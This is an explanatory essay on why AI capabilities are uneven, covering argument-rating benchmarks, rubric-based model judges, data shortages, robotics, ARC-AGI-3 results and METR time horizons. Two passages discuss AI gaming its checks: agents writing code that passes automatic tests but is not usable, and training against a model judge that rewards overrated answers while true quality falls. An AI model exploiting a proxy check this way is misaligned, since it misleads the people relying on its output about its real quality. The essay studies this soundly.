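In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used a test called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), since METR (2026) had included it among five tasks when assessing Opus 5.5 in September. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes LMCA as a test of reasoning about questions that have no known answer and no accepted method for finding one, such as whether people have free will. The test uses questions about arguments instead of conclusions, because philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, can still agree that a particular objection to it is weak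 or beside the point.

Each item in LMCA pairs a short text that takes a position with a critique of that text. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central the point it attacks is to the position, how successfully it attacks that point, and whether its claims are true. They also give it an overall rating. A model then rates the same critiques without access to the experts' ratings. According to Epoch AI, the test now has 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings.

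A model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. A model that ranked critiques at random would score about zero. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the critiques, and their level of agreement suggested a realistic maximum of about 85. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them, so LMCA can show that a model is catching up with people but could not easily show that it had overtaken them.

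METR has seen weak judgement in research too. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

### One piece of code, two graders

Marking the same piece of work twice, once with an automatic test and once as a whole, is more informative than comparing mathematics with philosophy. The two fields differ in many ways besides how easy their answers are to check, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of ease of checking.

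In 2025, METR tested AI agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Automatic tests checked whether the agents' code worked, and people then judged whether the projects could use it. The agents often wrote code that worked but nobody could easily use as it was. Some of it had too few tests of its own, broke the project's formatting rules or was badly written. METR concluded that automatically scored benchmarks may overestimate what agents can do.

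One would expect the gap if training improves whatever the check covers. Tests check whether code works, but not whether the next programmer can understand it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cites the result as one reason its own figures, which come from automatically scored tasks, are weak evidence of whether AI can take over whole jobs.

The experiment was small, and one of METR's researchers warned readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously. It used agents from early 2025, which were far weaker than today's. Reviewers also often send back human code, so part of the drop may be because review is stricter than testing.

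### Whether skills carry over

How long this gap lasts depends on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in June 2026 that AI performance follows a lower curve on tasks without a check than on tasks with one. Anthropic instead interprets the evidence as showing that the skills it tracks improve together.

Both could be right, because a lower curve can rise just as fast. Suppose the difficulty of the checkable tasks AI can do doubles every four months. If AI can manage only a sixteenth of that difficulty on uncheckable tasks, but this also doubles every four months, uncheckable work will stay four doublings, or 16 months, behind. If it doubles only every eight months, the delay keeps growing. If both started at the same level, uncheckable work would be one year behind after two years and two years behind after four. A constant 16-month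 delay would give people some time in which AI is good at proofs and poor at judgement, while a growing delay could shape the long-term future.

Some evidence suggests that recent gains have been uneven. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch notes that developers have deliberately targeted these areas, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically, so progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. But progress did not clearly accelerate on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which is also scored automatically. Epoch suggests this may be because models take that test without outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. If so, automatic checking speeds up progress only on tasks where developers choose to use it in training.

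Cooper and colleagues provide more direct evidence, which partly supports each side. Models that were better in general were also better at judging arguments, as one would expect if skills rise together. But letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help, although such reasoning had produced rapid gains in coding and mathematics. This suggests that much of what models had learned from checkable problems did not carry over to philosophy. The experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may differ.

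METR's ratings of AI-designed tests suggest that AI is improving at tasks whose answers are hard to check, since the best models went from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year. It is much harder to say whether the lag behind easy-to-check tasks is growing, because "borderline above the bar" is not a point on a numerical scale. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

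### Rubrics and model judges

Developers can try to make more work checkable rather than wait for skills to carry over. They often do this by having a second model judge the answers, because experts are too slow to mark them all. Cooper and colleagues' raters take about 5 to 15 minutes on a short critique. At ten minutes each, marking a million answers would take one person more than 80 working years.

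A judge usually works from a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do. Suppose a town asks a model whether to close its main street to cars. An expert might write a rubric that gives 2 points for naming the groups affected, 3 for estimating the effect on shops and 5 for dealing with the strongest objection. The judge gives each item a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the reward is Σ*ws* / Σ*w*, where *w* is the number of points for that item. An answer that does the first two things perfectly but ignores the objection gets 5/10. Training then compares this reward with those of the other answers in the group, as it does in mathematics.

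The expert writes the rubric once, and the judge can use it on any number of answers. Wei describes the same advantage for answer keys and software tests, which take work to prepare but then make checking quick. A rubric gives a task three of Wei's five properties, because the judge can score an answer in seconds, many copies of the judge can run at once, and the scores rank the answers. It does not guarantee the other two, which are that experts agree on what a good answer is and that the judge's marks track quality.

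One of Cooper and colleagues' examples shows that a judge can follow a rubric carefully and still be wrong. The position it had to consider is a playful attempt to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that her beliefs are never wrong. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and one can report a moral belief without making a moral claim. Three experts rated the critique's strength at 0.00, 0.00 and 0.10, but Claude Opus 4 rated it at 0.9. The model gave a tidy explanation under each heading of the rubric and called the objection a well-known point about arguments of this kind. A better critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since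 to say that all her beliefs are true is partly to say that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. All three experts gave this critique full marks for strength.

The rubric divided one difficult judgement into several smaller ones, but the model still had to make each of them. Cooper and colleagues describe the failure as fairly typical, with the model reaching a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. Showing it worked examples first made it reason more thoroughly and prevented some, but not all, of these errors.

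A judge that is right most of the time may be good enough for comparing a few essays, but its errors matter more in training. Cooper and colleagues found hard cases for their test by having models write large numbers of critiques and picking out many on which their best judges disagreed. Training against a judge also searches through large numbers of answers, and it rewards the ones that the judge overrates. The judge's rating can then keep rising after the true rating has begun to fall, as the proxy's rating did in OpenAI's 2022 experiment with reward models.

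Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) predicts that people will publish documents with a checklist showing whether Claude, Gemini and GPT each consider the facts accurate, the logic consistent, the main idea new and the writing readable. Suppose each model wrongly approves 20% of bad documents. If their errors are independent, all three will approve only 0.8% of them. But if they make the same errors because they learned the same misconceptions from similar training text, all three will still approve 20%. Factual errors are probably easier to catch than errors about whether an idea is new or an argument is good, because a judge can look facts up.

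What judges can eventually assess depends partly on whether checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, and AI safety researchers disagree about that. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks solutions are usually easy to verify. Wentworth doubts this, and says that if he believed it, most of his other views about AI would come to resemble Christiano's. If checking is usually easier, a judge no smarter than the model it grades can still help improve it, and better rubrics should gradually shrink the gap. If it isn't, some work will stay hard to check however good the judges become, and people will struggle as much as models to tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

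## Training data, the physical world and unfamiliar tasks

Three of the axes in the catalogue (amount of data, physical contact and familiarity) depend on what a model has had the chance to learn from. Even when a developer can check a model's answers, the model still needs something to practise on. Programmers have put billions of lines of code online, but nobody has recorded the movements of a million people folding shirts. The three axes overlap, because physical work is short of data and the model has seen few or no examples of an unfamiliar task.

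### Many prices and few recessions

Grue_Slinky illustrated the dataset axis with microeconomics and macroeconomics. A supermarket chain with 500 shops and 20,000 products can record the price and sales of 10 million items every week. The US government has about 320 quarterly GDP figures, which go back to 1947 and cover only 12 recessions.

With so few examples, a program can't distinguish a real pattern from a coincidence. Suppose it tests 10,000 rules for predicting whether a recession will be mild or severe, and none is better than a coin toss. Each rule has a 1 in 4,096 chance of being right about all 12 recessions, so on average, two or three will have a perfect record. If there had been 40 recessions, the chance of even one rule getting them all right would be about one in 100 million.

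The supermarket can also experiment by charging different prices in two similar shops and comparing the sales, whereas nobody can rerun 2008 with a different interest rate. It also gets new figures every week, while economists wait three months for another GDP figure.

### Self-play and simulation

In some fields, developers can generate the data they lack. The best-known method is self-play, in which a program plays a game against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero started in 2017 with only the rules of chess. It played a game, recorded every position and who won, and adjusted its parameters to predict the winner better and to prefer the moves its search had rated highest. Then it played again with the new parameters. It played about 44 million games in nine hours and became stronger than the best chess program of the time. Self-play also keeps the difficulty suitable, because the opponent is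 always about as good as the player.

Language models can create puzzles in a similar way. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a loop in which a model invents new puzzles of a given type and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two tests in its reasoning series, which use grids of coloured squares stored as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning matched the numbers to the right colours, although nobody had told the model which number stood for which colour.

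Developers train robots in simulation, using a physics program that calculates what happens when, for example, a robot arm pushes a cup. Thousands of copies can run at once, faster than real time. Developers often vary the friction, weights and lighting at random, hoping the real world will resemble one of the variations.

Both methods need rules that someone can write down accurately and a result that a program can score. Chess, programming and proofs in Lean meet these conditions. Macroeconomics does not, because one must already know how an economy works to simulate it. Suppose people spend 80p of every extra pound they receive, but a simulation uses a figure of 50p. A model trained on that simulation will learn the wrong figure, even if it trains on a billion simulated years.

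### Languages with little text

Self-play helps little with languages that have little written text. A model can produce many sentences in a language it knows badly, but no program can reliably pick out the ones a native speaker would accept.

Global PIQA, a test from 2025, consists of questions that 335 researchers from 65 countries wrote by hand in 116 language varieties. Each question describes an everyday situation and offers two possible solutions, so guessing gets half of them right. The best models did well overall, but their accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in languages with less text, which is a large drop when guessing and a perfect score are only 50 points apart.

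The cause is partly linguistic and partly a lack of local knowledge. In one part of the test, more than half of the questions mention local foods, customs or traditions, so a model might understand every word and still not know how people in that region cook a particular dish. More text in the language would probably help with both. The models tested are a year old, and newer ones may do better.

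### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests as well as adults, but very hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that people see and move without effort, though both are extremely complicated, because these abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning, in his view, looks harder than it is because it evolved so recently that people are still bad at it.

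A shortage of data may explain much of the gap today. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, which would take one person more than 80,000 years to read without a break. A company would need more than 80,000 robots working day and night to collect that many years of physical experience within a year. Video can supply some of the missing data, although it does not record how hard someone grips an object. Stanford HAI describes tests of Google's video generator Veo 3 on more than 18,000 clips, in which it could simulate floating objects and solve mazes without being trained to do either.

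The paradox was still easy to see in 2025. According to Stanford HAI, robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, compared with 89.4% on RLBench, a test in which simulated robots handle objects. Driverless cars were the main exception.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A factory is much easier for a robot than a kitchen, though, because the same parts arrive in much the same way each time and engineers can rearrange the workplace to suit the robot. Even in a factory, a robot handling 1,000 parts in a shift would fail about 40 times at that rate, and someone would have to deal with each failure.

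Models that were not built for robots can now control them. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. It is even less certain that the model would do as well with a real body, since a simulation may leave out worn motors, loose cables and slippery floors. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the same model scored 41% on another robotics benchmark, Ember-0, where the previous record was 20%.

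These results are evidence against a strong version of the paradox, in which seeing and moving need something that language models can't acquire. They fit the data explanation better, since robots do best in simulations, where they can practice easily, and in factories, where conditions change little from day to day. But homes are also harder for other reasons, such as the variety of objects in them, so the comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right.

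### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

A model may also do well on a task only because it has seen similar ones. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. In 2025, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, for instance that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

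ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests this ability. It consists of small video games that the foundation's own studio invented. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The games come with no instructions and no stated goal. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge is little help.

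A player therefore has to experiment. They might press a key, see a blue square move, and find that it stops at a grey line. They might then guess that the line is a wall and that the square has to reach the other side. The first level is easy enough that players sometimes win it by accident. Later levels combine everything the player has worked out so far.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the model gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a limit on the extra credit for using fewer actions than the person. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a model that plays the first four as efficiently as people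 and fails the last gets about 67%. The final score is the average over all the games.

### From under 1% to 100%

All scores in the table are for games the foundation keeps private. The adapted setup lets a model use memory features its developer designed.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
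| Between July and September | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Decoder reports that the test's creators attributed Opus 5's lead to better reasoning, which let it explore and plan more independently. GPT-6 Astra then doubled Opus 5's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote itself notes in a compact algebra it invented for each game, recording where things were, what the controls did and which steps to take next. In the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it won.

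The two setups differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down and loses its private reasoning after each move. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the older parts when the record gets too long.

OpenAI had drawn attention to this in July, because it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish Pokémon FireRed and solve open problems in mathematics but not play simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old moves raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote only a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn.

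GPT-6 Astra's results support the same conclusion. In the standard setup, it scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it could do before each move. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. It therefore seems to have struggled in the standard setup mostly because it lost track of what it had discovered, rather than because it failed to discover it.

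The 100% score is the better guide to whether AI can learn an unfamiliar game, since people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The 70.3% score is more useful for comparing companies. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The jump is not unique to OpenAI, since ARC Prize lists 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Fable 5.2.

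A score of 100% is not the average person's score either. *ARC-AGI-3* states that humans can solve all of the games, but a game met this standard if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. People are much cheaper, however, since GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

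### How unfamiliar the games were

Developers could in principle have prepared their models by generating millions of similar games, as the foundation suspects they did with its earlier puzzles. Some models' scores look like the result of practising one type of puzzle. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation made such practice harder for ARC-AGI-3 by publishing only 25 games and deliberately making the private ones different. OpenAI has not published what GPT-6 Astra trained on, so nobody outside the company can rule out that its training data included similar games.

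Human help is another way to get a high score without general ability. In early tests, researchers wrote software to guide models through three of the public games. With one of these programs, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but stayed at 0% on a different one. By July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had found a strategy that worked much more widely, which they describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their software makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens on screen and use it to plan. Claude models reached about 99% on the public games this way without further training.

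An entry to the foundation's 2026 competition shows most clearly that a model can learn during play. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs a free model on a single graphics card without internet access. The system tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, and no part of the model changed in response to the test games.

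The model keeps what it learns this way only in its notes. Without those files, it would have to start the same game from scratch. So despite these results, language models still do not learn new tasks permanently, which is the weakness Mollick suggested might last.

Unlike most unfamiliar situations, every game also has a definite goal, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The foundation does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. Faisal reports that the foundation's next test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas. Models were weak at this in Epoch's experiment on inventing training techniques.

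### Where self-supervised learning helped

An early reply to Grue_Slinky predicted that self-supervised learning would make the dataset axis less important. In self-supervised learning, of which pretraining is the main example, the data itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

The prediction came true for work that people have written a lot about. In 2019, a company that wanted to sort complaints by topic usually needed thousands of complaints already sorted by hand. Now it can describe the topics to a language model in a paragraph. Robots have benefited too, since training mainly on text and images already teaches a model what a cup is and that it should stay upright.

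But self-supervised learning still needs data, even though it doesn't need labels, so it cannot make up for a lack of text in languages that few people write. In macroeconomics, a model can read everything economists have published and may come to know the subject as well as they do, but it still has the same 12 recessions to test its ideas on.

On unfamiliar tasks, by contrast, the gap shrank because developers got models to reason at length before answering, which raised scores on the foundation's original puzzles from 2019. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that models with only the first stage of training still did poorly on those puzzles in March 2026, however much text they had learned from.

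Money can fix some of the remaining data shortages. A government can pay people to write and record speech in a neglected language, and a company can deploy more robots to collect data. Data on recessions, however, will grow only as more recessions occur.

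## Short tasks and long tasks

AI models have few examples of long projects to learn from. The internet holds millions of finished programs but very few complete records of how a team spent two years writing one, including the plans it dropped and the bugs it spent a week tracking down. A model that learns mostly from what people publish will therefore have far more examples of ten-minute tasks than of ten-month projects.

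Mistakes also accumulate over a long task. An AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get through ten steps without a mistake 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Real agents can correct their mistakes, so this is a worst case, but they have to notice them first.

Feedback on long tasks also arrives late. A developer who scores an agent only at the end of a week-long task gets one score, when the same computers could have produced hundreds of scores on ten-minute tasks. It is also hard to tell from that score which of several thousand steps to change.

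### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The horizon indicates the difficulty of the task rather than the model's running time, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not one long task, because 1,000 people could do them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

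Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out a particular type of file from a list of four. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The method has four steps:

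1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.
2. The model attempts each task, usually six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, *p*, from the length of the task, *t*. The formula is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*, where α and β are constants for that model.
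4. The 50% horizon is the length at which *p* is one half. The left side of the formula is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and β sets how quickly those odds fall as tasks get longer. If β is about 0.69, each doubling of length halves the odds. A model with a one-hour horizon then has even odds on a one-hour task, two-to-one odds on a half-hour task, and four-to-one odds, or an 80% chance of success, on a 15-minute task.

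The formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

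The human times are also less reliable than they look, because METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst among the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it put at eight hours or more.

### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR then enlarged its task suite and measured some of the same models again.

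| Model | Released | 50% horizon, first suite (170 tasks) | 50% horizon, second suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |

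*I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the figure for Opus 4.6. A month earlier, its author had guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By May, models had become too capable for the suite to measure well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR then assembled longer and harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that, on the tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

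The two ends of this path give a rough check on the doubling time. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings (log₂ 27). Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, that is one doubling every 4.2 months. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced a horizon of about 47 hours over the same period.

The mismatch is not alarming, because the starting and final figures come from different tasks. It would disappear if the newest model scored 47 hours on the old tasks, which is 1.7 times its score on the new ones. METR's earlier change of suite multiplied GPT-5's horizon by 1.55 and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by more than half. The doubling time also depends on the period chosen. On the second suite, horizons doubled every 131 days counting from 2023, but every 89 days counting from 2024.

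The pace of growth is still more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, using different assumptions about how long tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error changed with task length, for instance if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not test for such a change.

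Kwa and colleagues expected horizons to reach a working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from the best model's 27 hours, they will reach 167 hours in less than ten months, around September 2027. In that case, AI's weakness at long software tasks is temporary.

### A constant chance of failure

A 50% success rate is too low for most work, so the horizon at higher rates matters more in practice. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to calculate it. Suppose we measure a task's length by the minutes a person would need, and an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay the same way, so Ord calls *h* the agent's half-life.

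Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. One would expect this if a long task consists of many small ones and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

The 80% horizon is the task length *t* at which 2^(−*t*/*h*) equals 0.8. Solving for *t* gives *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32*h*. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes.

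Ord's curve and METR's are fairly close up to the 50% horizon and diverge beyond it. The table uses a one-hour horizon and, for METR's curve, a slope at which the odds of success halve each time task length doubles.

| Length of task | METR's curve | Ord's constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
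| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts, and the shortfall is larger for later models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. GPT-5's were 137 and 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), a ratio of 0.18. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of 0.07. If today's best models resemble any of these three, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon between two and seven hours, rather than the 8.7 hours Ord's model predicts.

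Ord changed his mind in February 2026 after an analysis by Fergus Hamilton. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concluded that agents probably become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. Hamilton had fitted curves with an extra parameter, the shape, which is 1 if the risk of failure is constant and below 1 if the risk seems to fall. He found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people.

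Length makes AI jagged only if AI's success rate falls faster than people's as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If they failed at a constant rate, they would succeed on only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Perhaps people are better than AI at catching their own mistakes. Ord points out, however, that a mixture of good and bad workers would produce the same pattern even if each of them failed at a constant rate.

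The same doubt applies to AI, because tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on one kind of task and one hour on another, and the two are equally common. Its average success rate is 25% at eight hours and 12.5% at 16 hours, whereas a single constant failure rate would have reduced it to about 6% (25% squared) at 16 hours. Nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier kind of task, so the averages alone make the agent appear to grow more reliable as it works, even though its failure rate on each kind is constant.

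Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no horizon curve of METR's type can rule out a risk of failure that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same task give more information, because two runs will usually have the same result if tasks differ a lot. Zhao compared repeated runs in METR's data and found no evidence that the risk declines. For the five leading models in METR's first data release, the risk seemed to rise, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. But this depends on several assumptions that nobody can check with these data. In the second release, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed.

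Whether a model succeeds clearly depends largely on the task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. A 50% horizon therefore mostly means that a model can do about half the tasks of that length, and only partly that its results on a given task vary from run to run.

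### Horizons outside software

In July 2025, METR used existing tests to measure time horizons in fields beyond software. It found exponential growth there too, but the horizons differed greatly in length. Leading models had horizons of roughly an hour or more on competition mathematics, science questions and programming contests. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, though these grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driver-assistance software improved much more slowly, with the distance it could cover between human interventions doubling less than once a year.

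In some fields, length hardly predicted difficulty. A question about an hour-long video may depend on a single scene, and a model that can find the scene will do about as well as on a two-minute clip. Ord notes that AI cannot solve some spatial puzzles that take people seconds, yet can quickly do routine calculations that would take a person a very long time.

METR expects models' time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. This weakens the case for treating task length as the main axis. If models can manage an hour of mathematics but only a minute of clicking through a graphical interface, then the kind of task is a better predictor of success than its length.

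### Task lengths inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how coding agents are changing the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) gives the main figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without human help, agents complete 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Some researchers still use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

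Length could in theory explain why agents are so much better at checking training runs than at working on inference code. If each doubling of length halves the odds of success, the coding tasks would have to be about 11 times as long as the checks. But it seems at least as likely that watching a training run is easier for an agent than rewriting complicated software, regardless of length.

The success rate of 46% suggests that agents' 50% horizon inside OpenAI is around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. Naam thinks gaps like this prove that the best-known forecasts are wrong. He compares OpenAI's and Google's internal data with METR horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For September, the best models' estimated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's real figure and 177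 times Google's, so the real figures are about 12 and nine minutes.

Epoch's tests of AI on its own office work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the top two on Epoch's own index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

Naam's largest ratios exaggerate the gap, however, because they rely on an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which METR never measured. METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. The ratios between the 50% and 80% horizons of earlier models suggest an 80% horizon of two to seven hours, which is 10 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, he gets lower ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

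The best explanation for the remaining discrepancy is that METR and OpenAI may be timing different people. METR's times come from skilled professionals who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If OpenAI counts the time its own researchers would need, a 12-minute job there could take one of METR's contractors between one hour and 3.6 hours. This overlaps with the range of two to seven hours, so the two sets of figures may not conflict. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents did about as well on the staff's jobs as their horizons predicted when the jobs were measured by the contractors' times, but they had only a few such jobs.

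Impossible tasks may account for more of the gap. METR made sure that at least one person could complete each task in its first suite, but nobody does this for ordinary work, where a researcher may ask for something that can't be done. Suppose 15% of requests at a company are impossible. An agent must then complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, or odds of 16 to one instead of four to one. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, this alone makes the 80% horizon four times shorter.

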